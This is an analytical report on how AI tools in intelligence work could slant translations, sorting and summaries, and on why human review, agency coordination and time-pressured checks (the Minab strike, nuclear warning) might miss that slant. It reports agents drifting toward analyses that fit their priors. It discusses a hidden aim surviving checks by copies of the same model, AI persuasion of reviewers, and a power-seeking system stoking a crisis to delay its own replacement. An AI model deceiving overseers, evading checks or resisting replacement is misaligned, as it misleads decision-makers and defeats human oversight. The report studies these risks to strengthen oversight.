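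Another of the three experiments shows how an agent can reach the answer it started with. Yang gave the agents medical records in which an exposure did raise the risk of throat cancer, and told them that the exposure was either alcohol or a COVID-19 vaccine. After finding the correct analysis, Claude Opus 4.8 ran about one more command on average when the exposure was alcohol, and between four and five more when it was the vaccine. In 66 percent of the vaccine runs, but only 6 percent of the alcohol runs, it ended up preferring a flawed analysis that hid some of the harm. The CIA's analysts treated the satellite images of Curveball's sites in much the same way.

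Yang calls this evidence suggestive, and it was weaker in the geopolitical task. Not every model has the problem. One agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave nearly the same yes-or-no answers whatever the label in both the medical and geopolitical tasks, often because it applied a fixed rule.

It can be right to use prior knowledge. An analyst should read the same troop movement differently in a country that has invaded its neighbours twice and in one that never has. It becomes a problem when two people, or a person and a machine, both add the same prior. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an attack, or odds of 1 to 4, and asks an AI tool how strongly this week's evidence points to one. The evidence should triple the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. But if the tool also factors in the country's reputation for aggression and, without saying so, reports the evidence as twice as strong,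 the analyst arrives at 6 to 4, or 60 percent. The analyst's 20 percent already reflected that reputation, so it has been counted twice.

Clearer instructions can reduce the effect. In the original medical task, the agent GLM-5.2 analyzed the same data and found alcohol harmful in every run but the vaccine harmful in only 12 percent of runs. After Yang specified exactly which effect to estimate and which measurements had been taken after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46 percent, which still left a gap of 54 points. Yang knew the right method and could spell it out, but an analyst who wants to know whether the general is about to attack can rarely be that specific.

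## Where would slanted output be least checked?

In Yang's experiments, clearer instructions removed only part of the slant, so people or other programs would have to catch the rest. American intelligence agencies check their reports in several ways, but most of these checks start from English text that a person or program has already selected and translated. A slant introduced during selection or translation can get past all of those checks.

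### What the existing checks examine

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, sets the main rules for analysis in all 18 agencies. Analysts must be objective, keep policy preferences out of their judgments, deliver their work in time and use all the relevant information available. They must also meet nine more detailed standards, which require them, for example, to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumption, consider other explanations and tell readers when a judgment has changed.

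Directive 203 also defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45 percent chance and "likely" or "probably" as a 55 to 80 percent chance. In the invented crisis described earlier, the estimated chance of an attack was 22 percent based on faithful summaries and 69 percent based on slanted ones. An analyst would write "unlikely" for the first estimate and "likely" for the second, and both reports would meet the standard. A reviewer can check that the word fits the analyst's evidence, but that check would miss the slant, which is in the evidence itself.

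Analysts must also acknowledge significant information that goes against their judgments. NSA's October 1964 chronology of the Tonkin incident would break this rule, because NSA had the 53 reports it left out. But if an AI tool drops the attaché's report from a summary, an analyst who reads only the summary can't acknowledge the report and will appear to have followed the rule.

Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206), analysts add numbered endnotes so that readers can find the reports behind each claim. They should cite the "most original source" that is in a form suitable for analysis. If the analyst doesn't read the general's language, that source will usually be NSA's English report of his call. A sceptical reader who follows the endnote will find the same words, "ready to fire", that appear in the assessment.

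Under Directive 206, analysts must take the description of a secret source from the original report, and must note and explain any substantial change. This keeps the description from drifting as authors copy it, but it also preserves any errors in the original. Defense HUMINT described the informant from the Iraqi National Congress as reliable although its own officer suspected the informant had been coached, and an analyst following the directive would have repeated that description.

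Readers also can't tell from the endnotes what is missing. Analysts may list material they considered that did not support a judgment, but they don't have to, and ODNI forbids them to add such references only to show how widely they searched. In a crisis, an agency can issue a report and add the sources up to 30 days later.

ODNI encourages a short statement on the overall strengths and weaknesses of the sources. For the Iraq estimate, an honest statement would have shown readers that one man had supplied nearly all the reports on mobile laboratories. This is probably the part of Directive 206 that best guards against double counting, but only if the analyst knows which reports share a source.

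| Check | What it examines | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 | Whether the reasoning and wording fit the evidence | That the evidence reached the analyst intact |
| Directive 206 | Whether a reader can trace a claim to a report | That the report matches the recording or interview behind it |
| Supervisory review | Logic, prose and consistency with earlier articles | That the earlier articles were sound |
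| Coordination between agencies | Whether other agencies accept the text | That they have separate evidence, or at least separate ways of reading it |
| Recorded dissent | Disagreements that an agency will put in writing | That somebody knows enough to disagree |
| Notices about fabricated sources | Sources that an agency has found out | That readers will connect the notice with the old reports |

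ODNI and the individual agencies also score finished products against the standards. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether the scoring method is reliable and valid. Even a reliable method would reveal little about translation, because the evaluators judge the product and not the recordings behind it. Analysts can complain about bias within their own agency and then to ODNI's analytic ombuds, an official who looks into such complaints in confidence, but this process starts only if someone suspects bias.

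Notices about fabricated sources have no obvious equivalent for AI models. Suppose NSA discovers in October that its translation model has been using "ready to fire" too often in its translations since April. If an informant had been lying since April, an agency could at least search for his reports. Under Directive 206, an endnote must give a report's issuing agency, date and identifier, but it doesn't have to name the person or program that translated the original. Someone would have to trace each assessment back to its reports, and each report back to a version of the model.

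Federal News Network describes a December 2024 standard on how analysts cite open-source and commercial information, including services powered by AI. The standard would help an agency trace the influence of an AI service it had bought to read foreign newspapers. It would not cover NSA's translations of intercepts, which are neither open-source nor commercial information. Gerald McMahon's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (Belfer Center, 2024) recommended amending the analytic standards to deal with AI tools.

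### Which tasks get the weakest checking

How well people can check an AI's output on a task depends on who can read the original, whether an omission leaves a trace, whether the checker is independent of the tool, and whether there is time to check. This table ranks seven tasks from the least checked to the most. The ranking is a judgment based on public rules and the two historical cases, because the agencies don't publish how many translations or summaries they review.

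| Rank | Task | Who can read the original? | Does an omission leave a trace? | Is the checker independent? | Is there time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sorting | Linguists, who have no reason to open rejected items | Only in the tool's logs, if the agency keeps them | No routine check is public | Not for millions of items |
| 2 | Translation | Linguists who know the language | Not in the English text | Yes, if a linguist reviews it | For some items |
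| 3 | Source descriptions | The officers who handle the source | Perhaps in the source's file, which few people can open | Only if someone outside the case vets the source | Usually |
| 4 | Fusion | Specialists at each collecting agency | Only if the tool lists its inputs | Yes, if the specialists use their own material | Months for some estimates, minutes for targeting |
| 5 | Summarising | Analysts with access to the reports | Yes, if the agency records what the tool received | Yes, if the analyst reads the reports first | Often only hours |
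| 6 | Articles for the daily brief | The analysts who contributed | Sometimes, if an editor asks about dissent | Yes, while people edit | About a day |
| 7 | Key judgments in an NIE | Representatives of several agencies, mostly in English | Often, since each agency can look for its own evidence | Yes, unless the agencies share a model | Normally months, but three weeks for Iraq |

The columns on originals and omissions carry the most weight in this ranking. A reviewer who can't see the original can only improve the wording, however much time they have. This is why source descriptions rank below summaries, even though agencies usually have longer to check them. Curveball's case lasted three years, but the time was of little use because analysts could neither meet him nor read the Germans' full file.

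Slanted sorting would be checked less than slanted translation. A mistranslated call still reaches a reader, who may find it odd and ask for the recording, but readers don't know that a rejected call exists. Spot checks would help little if important calls are rare. Suppose a tool rejects a million calls a day and 100 of them matter. A linguist who opened 1,000 rejected calls at random would have about a 10 percent chance of finding even one that mattered. Other collection can partly compensate, because a satellite may photograph what a rejected call would have revealed.

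The order in the middle of the table is less certain. A fusion tool that lets users open every input would be easier to check than a summary without references. The table leaves out briefing because the agencies haven't announced that they use AI for it.

### Do key judgments really get more checking?

Judging by the public rules, sorting and translation seem to get less checking than key judgments. Agency representatives review a National Intelligence Estimate line by line, but Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 contain no rule on how to translate messages or choose which ones to read.

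However, this is weak evidence about what happens inside a listening post. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* lists separate directives on human intelligence and foreign-language capability. Another directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers AI. Agencies also have internal procedures, and the official task list for language analysts includes reviewing translated material for quality.

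The Tonkin case also shows that a translation can be checked better than most key judgments are. Phu Bai and San Miguel each translated the same intercept, and their disagreement exposed the problem, but the check failed because the second translation came too late.

The case is weaker for source descriptions. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how good their sources are, and since Iraq the National Intelligence Council has required agencies to verify the reliability of sources used in an estimate. In practice, though, the agency that handles a source usually has to check its own work, and outsiders depend on its honesty and effort.

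Key judgments get the most checking, but mostly against other text. Even so, coordination failed to catch a hedge missing from the Iraq estimate's key judgments, although anyone could have noticed the omission by comparing two passages in the same document. The hypothesis is therefore most convincing when narrowed to the claim that far fewer people compare a translation, a rejected call or a source's description with the original than compare a key judgment with the draft beneath it.

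This matters more if Scowcroft was right that decision-makers question predictions more than facts, because tasks near the top of the ranking produce the facts and tasks near the bottom produce the predictions.

### How well people check a machine

A human reviewer may still miss a slant in AI output because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may favour a system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it.

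Most of the evidence closest to military intelligence comes from an aircraft recognition exercise. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, after participants answered, a human analyst or an AI system recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change theirs.

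People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Some of these changes were improvements, so the figures measure how willing people were to follow the AI, not how often they made mistakes. The figures also compare different people, so they don't show that a short training course would make an analyst trust AI more. But they are a reason to test reviewers after such a course rather than assume it worked.

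Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same exercise to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer about 8 percent of the time when it was wrong. The figure for the public was about 18 percent. (The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which count rounds with correct advice as well.)

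Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training explains the difference, though they did not test this. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The two groups also took part three years apart, one before chatbots became common and one after.

The study also reports that participants in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of rounds counted is close to the number expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which people kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. Distrust can still be deadly, as it was in 1988, when the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. Telling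 reviewers to trust AI less is therefore not a safe remedy by itself.

Participants in these experiments had the picture in front of them and gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so the results are most relevant to a linguist who has both the recording and the machine's translation. An editor of the daily brief, who doesn't have the source material, would probably do worse. The experiments also could not test whether people overlook something because a machine failed to alert them to it. A slanted sorting tool would cause that kind of mistake, so the experiments provide no evidence on how people would handle sorting, the task with the weakest checks.

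A tool's good reputation may make people less likely to notice its slant. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested. That is sensible if the adviser was tested for the right fault, but a test of overall accuracy can miss a slant. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A linguist who has found nothing wrong in 200 translations will probably read the next one less carefully.

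Unlike the cadets, an analyst who drafts with an AI tool sees the tool's wording first. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant that suggested text for one side of a debate on whether social media is good for society. It cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed both the opinions people expressed in their writing and the attitudes they held afterwards.

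If the same happens to analysts, someone drafting with a slanted tool might come to believe the slanted version and defend it sincerely when another agency objected. However, people may hold their views about social media more loosely than a specialist holds an assessment of a foreign army. Professional analysts also have evidence to consult and colleagues to answer to.

Questioning the tool may not help much either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. They shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group, and AI shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

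An analyst who asks a tool "are you sure he meant ready to fire?" could therefore get a very convincing defence of a wrong answer. The experiment tested attitudes to policy, which can't be checked against a recording, so it doesn't measure how often a tool would persuade an expert on a question of fact. It suggests that a reviewer should check the original before asking the tool to justify its answer.

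Warning people about an AI's values may make them reject more of its suggestions without making them better at finding the slanted ones. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant's suggestions after seeing an overview of its supposed values. But most of the suggestions were neutral with respect to those values, so people may have become more likely to reject suggestions of every kind.

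### When the same model drafts and checks

An agency could avoid some of these human weaknesses, such as boredom after 200 translations, by having AI check AI. A second copy of the drafting model can catch slips such as the missing hedge in the Iraq estimate, because comparing two passages is a different task from writing them.

Checking by a second copy of the model is much less useful against a slant that comes from the model itself. If training has taught the model to read an ambiguous verb as a threat, the second copy will probably read it the same way and approve the translation. A hidden aim could also survive the check, because every copy would have it and the checker could pass a slanted draft without any message from the copy that wrote it. A tendency to flatter the reader would weaken the check if both copies knew who the reader was, though the agency could reduce this problem by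 not telling the checker.

Sharing a model between agencies weakens coordination too. Suppose a general's verb has two equally likely meanings, and each agency's translator picks the right one 80 percent of the time. If two agencies choose independently and both report "ready to fire", they have a 94 percent chance of being right. With three agencies, the chance is more than 98 percent. But if the agencies all use copies of one model that give the same answer, the chance stays at 80 percent however many of them agree.

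A reader of the finished estimate would struggle to tell these situations apart, because in both, several agencies have signed the judgment and none has recorded a dissent. Agencies that share a model could reproduce the false unanimity of Western services over Iraq even if they had collected their evidence separately.

Shared models can also create false disagreement. If the heads of two agencies expect different conclusions, a sycophantic model may give each agency's analysts the one their own head expects. Policymakers would see a dispute between two groups of experts and might conclude that the evidence was evenly balanced, even though both groups had used the same model to analyze the same evidence.

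Buying models from different companies helps, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models can share blind spots, as the six that graded translations for Zouhar and colleagues did. An agency can measure the overlap by giving two models the same difficult passages and counting how often they make the same mistake.

### When AI makes checking cheaper

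The best reply to these worries is that agencies never had enough linguists to check everything, and AI can direct the ones they have to the translations most likely to be wrong. Suppose an agency translates 10,000 intercepts a day with AI and gets 300 of them wrong, while its linguists have time to check 500. The agency could have a second model translate the same intercepts, then send its linguists only the passages where the two translations differ.

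The invented figures below assume that a second model disagrees with 240 of the mistranslations if it is independent of the first model, but with only 30 if it is similar to it. In both cases it also disagrees with 260 correct translations. Linguists use any leftover checks on translations chosen at random.

| How linguists choose what to check | Mistranslations found, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
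| Disagreements with an independent second model | 240 |
| Disagreements with a similar second model | About 36 |

An independent model would catch enough errors that AI-assisted translation could be better checked than translation was before AI. In 1964, a second reading had to come from a second station, and it arrived too late. Software could have produced one within seconds. Even with an independent model, 60 of the 300 mistranslations would remain because both models made them, and those would look more trustworthy for having passed a check.

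Cheap second opinions could help with sorting as well. Random spot checks find little among a million rejected calls, but an agency could give a different program the opposite task of searching all of them for evidence that no attack is coming. It might recover items like the attaché's report on crews going on leave. This would work only if the agency stored the rejected material.

A program could check source descriptions by comparing each new report with everything in the source's file and flagging any doubt that the description left out. It would have missed the warning about Curveball that a German official gave over lunch, and it could not check a file held by a foreign service that refused to share it.

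The report also has to show where the second translation differs from the first. If the models disagree about the general's verb and the system prints only the more confident version, the analyst is no better off. The English text should show both meanings until someone who knows the language has listened to the call. That makes linguists more valuable, but an agency that sees two programs agree on most messages may be tempted to employ fewer of them, and disagreements would then accumulate with nobody qualified to settle them.

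## What happens to human review when a crisis leaves hours or minutes?

An agency with enough linguists to settle disagreements between two translation programs on a normal day may have far too few when a crisis breaks. AI speeds up translating, sorting and drafting, but a person still needs about as long as before to listen to a call or read an agent's file. As the tools get faster, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, and leaders in a hurry have more reason to cut it.

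### How faster analysis uses up reviewers' time

Suppose ten people have an hour to review drafts about the foreign general's missile units, or 600 minutes between them. If analysts write 30 drafts in that hour, each gets 20 minutes, which may be long enough for a linguist to play the recording and check the verb. If an AI tool writes 600, each gets one minute. In that time a reviewer can check that the English makes sense, but a slanted draft would usually pass.

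The reviewers could instead spend 20 minutes on each of 30 drafts and let the other 570 through unread. If six of the 600 contained a slanted translation and the reviewers picked drafts at random, they would have about a one in four chance of opening at least one of them. The agency would need 200 reviewers to give all 600 drafts 20 minutes each.

Leaders also come to expect faster assessments. Suppose staff used to take eight hours to prepare an assessment, which left two hours for review before a ten-hour deadline. An AI tool now does the preparation in one hour, so the defence secretary asks for the assessment within two hours. That leaves one hour for review, half as much as before, although nobody meant to shorten it.

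A government may also hurry because it fears that its adversary is faster. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran in 2026, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Such speed is an advantage in battle, but it can leave two governments that are not yet at war with less time to think. If each starts with 24 hours to assess a warning, and they take turns cutting their own time to half of the other's, one of them will be down to 45 minutes after five cuts, even if neither has seen the other prepare an attack.

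### The Minab school strike

The best-documented recent case of review under time pressure is an American strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died.

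Most of what outsiders know about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations. Bloomberg's September report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry is the most detailed account, and Hindustan Times and The New Indian Express have summarised it.

In 2013 the school building was inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A playground and sports markings were also visible years before the strike. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. But the tool wasn't linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used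 AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. The database still listed the building as a military facility in 2026. Similarly, analysts in 2002 opened a fabricator's report and saw no warning because the notice about him was stored separately.

The target database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites testimony from a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database. He said internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, but staff fell far behind, and managers accepted this despite repeated warnings. This is one person's account, though it fits the other reports of old data.

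The 2019 note never reached the commanders, but other warnings did. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed rechecking. Two sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). That order makes sense for finding missile launchers, which move, but it can miss changes in how a fixed site is used, such as a building becoming a school.

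Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the operation, so staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. American forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By the White House's count, which Klare cites, they hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

Maven, the system that combines intelligence and proposes targets, made that pace possible. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours drafting a target list and checking that each target suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Maven's recommended targets for the first day included the site of the Minab school.

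Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders still took part in reviewing the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. The reviewers all started from the same wrong label, so several stages of review gave little more protection than one would have. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it looked at the site before the strike.

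This targeting error happened in a war that leaders had already decided to fight. No public account suggests that a misaligned AI caused it, or that Maven was biased toward choosing civilian buildings. It matters here because reviewers would be just as hurried when checking a slanted report as when checking an outdated one.

### Who was at fault?

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that other people were responsible for the data in the system and for spotting flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. If Palantir is right about who was responsible, some of the staff were relying on a check that nobody had asked the software to perform. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said these had already found some anomalies. The additions suggest that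 software could have made such a check before the war, though they don't prove that the earlier version malfunctioned.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the human analysts who had compiled the target lists and missed, or failed to record, public information about the school. Reviewers would normally also have confirmed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, and could have asked for image-comparison software to look for changes. Albergotti thinks AI might have prevented the disaster, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Lawfare also blames the Defense Department rather than the use of AI itself.

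Albergotti's sources spoke in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had relied too heavily on Maven. The two accounts are compatible, since some people left the record out of date and others then trusted software to detect the problem.

Defense One draws a different lesson, that Maven lets the military move from finding targets to selecting them faster than people can validate the steps. CNN's sources partly support this, since they said commanders' decision to ignore the alerts for the sake of speed had directly contributed to the strike. But the record had been wrong for years before there was any time pressure, and reviewers had looked at the building several times without correcting the record. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare recent images with old ones or to search the system that held the 2019 note. It is also unclear whether Central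 Command used target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

An official finding might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not published one by 23 October. According to Michigan Public (2026), a preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault. The officer leading the formal investigation reportedly gave Central Command a report in April. Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November midterm elections.

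By early July, the military had also not ordered a standard DIA review of all the intelligence on the strike, according to Cohen. One official said the formal investigation replaced that review. Cohen's sources thought leaders were trying to limit the damage, because a similar DIA review in 2025 had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. The agency's director later lost his job. Central Command shared what investigators had learned with only a handful of officers while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. An agency that hurries its first review needs to correct mistakes promptly afterwards, but here the correction was slow.

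### From choosing targets to starting a war

Officials usually have more time to decide whether to start a war than to choose a target. Even the rushed intelligence estimate on Iraq took three weeks. The decision to start a war also tends to depend on a few factual claims, such as whether a country has a certain weapon, so senior officials can spend hours on each one, which planners can't do for each of 1,000 targets in a few days.

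In the Minab case, the order for an overwhelming opening attack shortened the time for checking targets. The published accounts don't include how long Trump's advisers spent on the evidence about Iran's intentions, so the case also provides little information about how leaders reviewed the intelligence for the war itself.

The pattern applies more clearly to the intelligence work behind a war decision. A single claim about the general's missiles may rest on hundreds of intercepts and images that programs have sorted, translated and summarised in bulk. A president could deliberate for three weeks over claims whose supporting translations each got a minute of review. The extra weeks help only if somebody checks the original recordings. Analysts had about three years to discover that Curveball was lying, and the military had nearly seven years between the 2019 note and the strike on Minab.

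Some war decisions do have to be made within hours, especially when a leader is considering retaliation, as Johnson was over Tonkin, or a first strike against an attack that seems imminent. In these cases the intelligence helps to set the deadline, so a false report of an imminent attack can shorten the time available for checking it. The president has days to investigate if the general's order is translated as saying that his missile units must be "parked at the site" by Friday, but if the translation is "ready to fire", he may feel that he has to act before then. The linguists would then have much less time to discover that the verb has two meanings.

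An AI tool that both translated messages and graded their urgency, as the stations at Phu Bai and San Miguel did in 1964, would send its most alarming mistranslations by the fastest route, with the least review. An agency could reduce the problem by having someone else look at the original message and then grade its urgency.

### Nuclear warning

Warnings of a nuclear attack leave the least time. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could take 15 minutes or less. After sensors detected the launch and officers assessed it and reached the president, he might have less than ten minutes to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroyed them. He could also choose to wait, since the United States has more missiles on submarines at sea, so the pressure to respond before the attack lands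 comes partly from strategy.

In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack after data from an exercise got into the live system. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

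These officers had minutes, while the people reviewing the Minab target had days. But the officers could check the alarm against something independent of it, such as a separate sensor or their own knowledge of how an attack would begin. An AI system that merged satellite and radar data into one probability of attack might save a few seconds, but it would hide any disagreement between the two sources unless it also displayed their data separately.

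Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. Congress also made it policy, in the American defence law for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

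None of these commitments binds Russia or includes inspections. Chatham House thinks a binding international framework on military AI in general is unlikely in the short term, though a UN resolution of December 2025 encourages governments to discuss it. The 2022 pledge is the most relevant to slanted intelligence, because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the order to fire. A pledge covering only the final decision would not protect a president who received a slanted warning. Admiral Cooper said humans would "always make final decisions" on what to shoot in Iran, and by all public accounts they did at Minab.

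### When faster analysis gives people more time

AI can also leave more time for deliberation. In the earlier example, an assessment took eight hours to prepare and two to review, until a tool cut the preparation to one hour. The effect on reviewers depends on how leaders use the seven hours saved. The table assumes one team of reviewers and a tool that can prepare nine assessments as quickly as one.

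| What leaders ask for | Review time for each assessment |
|---|---|
| Before the tool: one assessment in ten hours | 2 hours |
| One assessment, still in ten hours | 9 hours |
| Nine assessments in ten hours | 1 hour |
| One assessment in two hours | 1 hour |
| Nine assessments in two hours | About 7 minutes |

In the second row, a linguist could listen to the general's call, an analyst could look for evidence that no attack is coming, and another agency could review the same material separately. AI could also help with the review. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope programs will compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have caught the error at Minab in seconds, even on the first day of a war, but somebody would still have had to act on it.

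In Iran, the military seems to have used much of the time it saved to hit more targets. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports of about 5,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and of a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 an hour. At 1,000 an hour, ten reviewers would have 36 seconds for each target, and giving each one 20 minutes would take more than 330 reviewers. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that the "friction" AI removes from targeting is where people verify and doubt.

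Intelligence agencies under less pressure than an army at war could limit the number of drafts to what their reviewers can handle, and set a minimum review time for any claim that might lead to war. The alerts in the Pentagon's system did not stop commanders who wanted to move quickly, so agencies could also make warnings about old or doubtful data harder to dismiss, for example by requiring a named official to record a reason.

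A minimum review time carries a risk, because some warnings are real. If the general does attack on Friday, a government that is still checking the translation of a verb could lose aircraft and lives. Leaders can reduce that risk by requiring less checking for precautions than for attacks. A president could reasonably put forces on alert and move aircraft away from exposed bases before the translation is checked, since he can reverse both steps the next day. The other side may still see these steps and become alarmed. He can't reverse a missile strike, so he should insist that a linguist listen to the call before he orders one.

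## How plausible is an AI that deliberately steers a state toward war?

A linguist who listens to the general's call can correct the verb regardless of why the AI tool chose it. But how much effort an agency should put into looking for a hidden aim depends on how likely one is. Nobody has documented an AI system deliberately steering a government toward war, so any estimate has to start from what would need to be true for that to happen.

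At least six conditions would have to hold:

1. The AI has a lasting aim that nobody intended.
2. A war or a long crisis would serve that aim.
3. The AI has enough information to tell that its output reaches leaders.
4. Its slant stays consistent across many separate uses.
5. The agency's checks miss the slant.
6. The leaders' decision is open to influence.

Researchers have seen models bluff in war games and exceed their authority in real incidents, but they haven't found a model with a stable aim that a war would serve. Checks are weakest for sorting and translation, and leaders are easiest to sway when they are undecided or want final reassurance.

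*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists basic awareness as a precondition for power-seeking AI. Some systems would have to be aware that they are AI systems, and of whether they are in training or in use. A system steering a war decision would need to be aware of more, including who will read its output and what they are deciding.

Steering consistently toward war is hard, because more alarming intelligence does not always make war more likely. If a tool translates the general's verb as "ready to fire", one president might strike first, while another might decide that attacking an army on full alert is too dangerous and open talks. The Iraq estimate could also support either choice, since its warning that a cornered regime might use its supposed weapons was a reason not to invade.

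The copy of the model that translates the call cannot determine which president will read the translation, but the copy that drafts the daily brief may have a good deal of information about him. A system with a hidden aim might therefore do better to translate accurately and slant only a few drafts, although people check drafts more closely than translations.

### Why a war might serve an AI's aim

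An AI that steered a state toward war would probably do so as a means to some other end. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) argues that many different aims would give a sufficiently capable system a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any aim. One way such a system might gain power, he writes, is to weaken human institutions, for instance "by sowing confusion, conflict, mistrust".

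A war could distract the people who oversee the system. Suppose an audit of an agency's drafting model turns up odd results, and the agency plans to replace the model in June. If a crisis begins in May, the agency will probably postpone the replacement to avoid changing tools during an emergency. Before the attack on Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old data because they were in a hurry.

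A war could also push governments to use AI more widely. Carlsmith says some people may knowingly deploy a system that could turn against them, for example in a military conflict. He compares such systems to chimpanzees intelligent enough to design vaccines and winning military strategies. Even if the chimpanzees were dangerous, people would find it hard not to use them if their rivals did. Maven fits this argument loosely, since it reached the whole Marine Corps seven months after the war with Iran began, but NATO had bought it the year before, so demand was already growing.

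Finally, a war could change how a system with a hidden aim acts. Such a system might behave well for years because humans would detect and stop any bid for power. Carlsmith points out that this calculation could change if something disrupted human civilisation badly enough. His example is the activity of other misaligned AI systems, but a large war could have the same effect.

### Why it might not

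An AI system runs on chips and electricity, and a war between great powers would endanger both. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and each new factory costs billions of dollars. Data centres and power stations are also obvious targets.

The system would need people as well. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed:

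- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help while it hid what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

An AI steering a state toward war could rely on the weapons the state already controls and on soldiers who would use them if lawfully ordered to. It would have to persuade only a few leaders, through reports they had asked for. But until machines can repair power lines and make chips without human help, a system that gains from staying in operation has a strong reason to avoid a war that kills the people who do this work.

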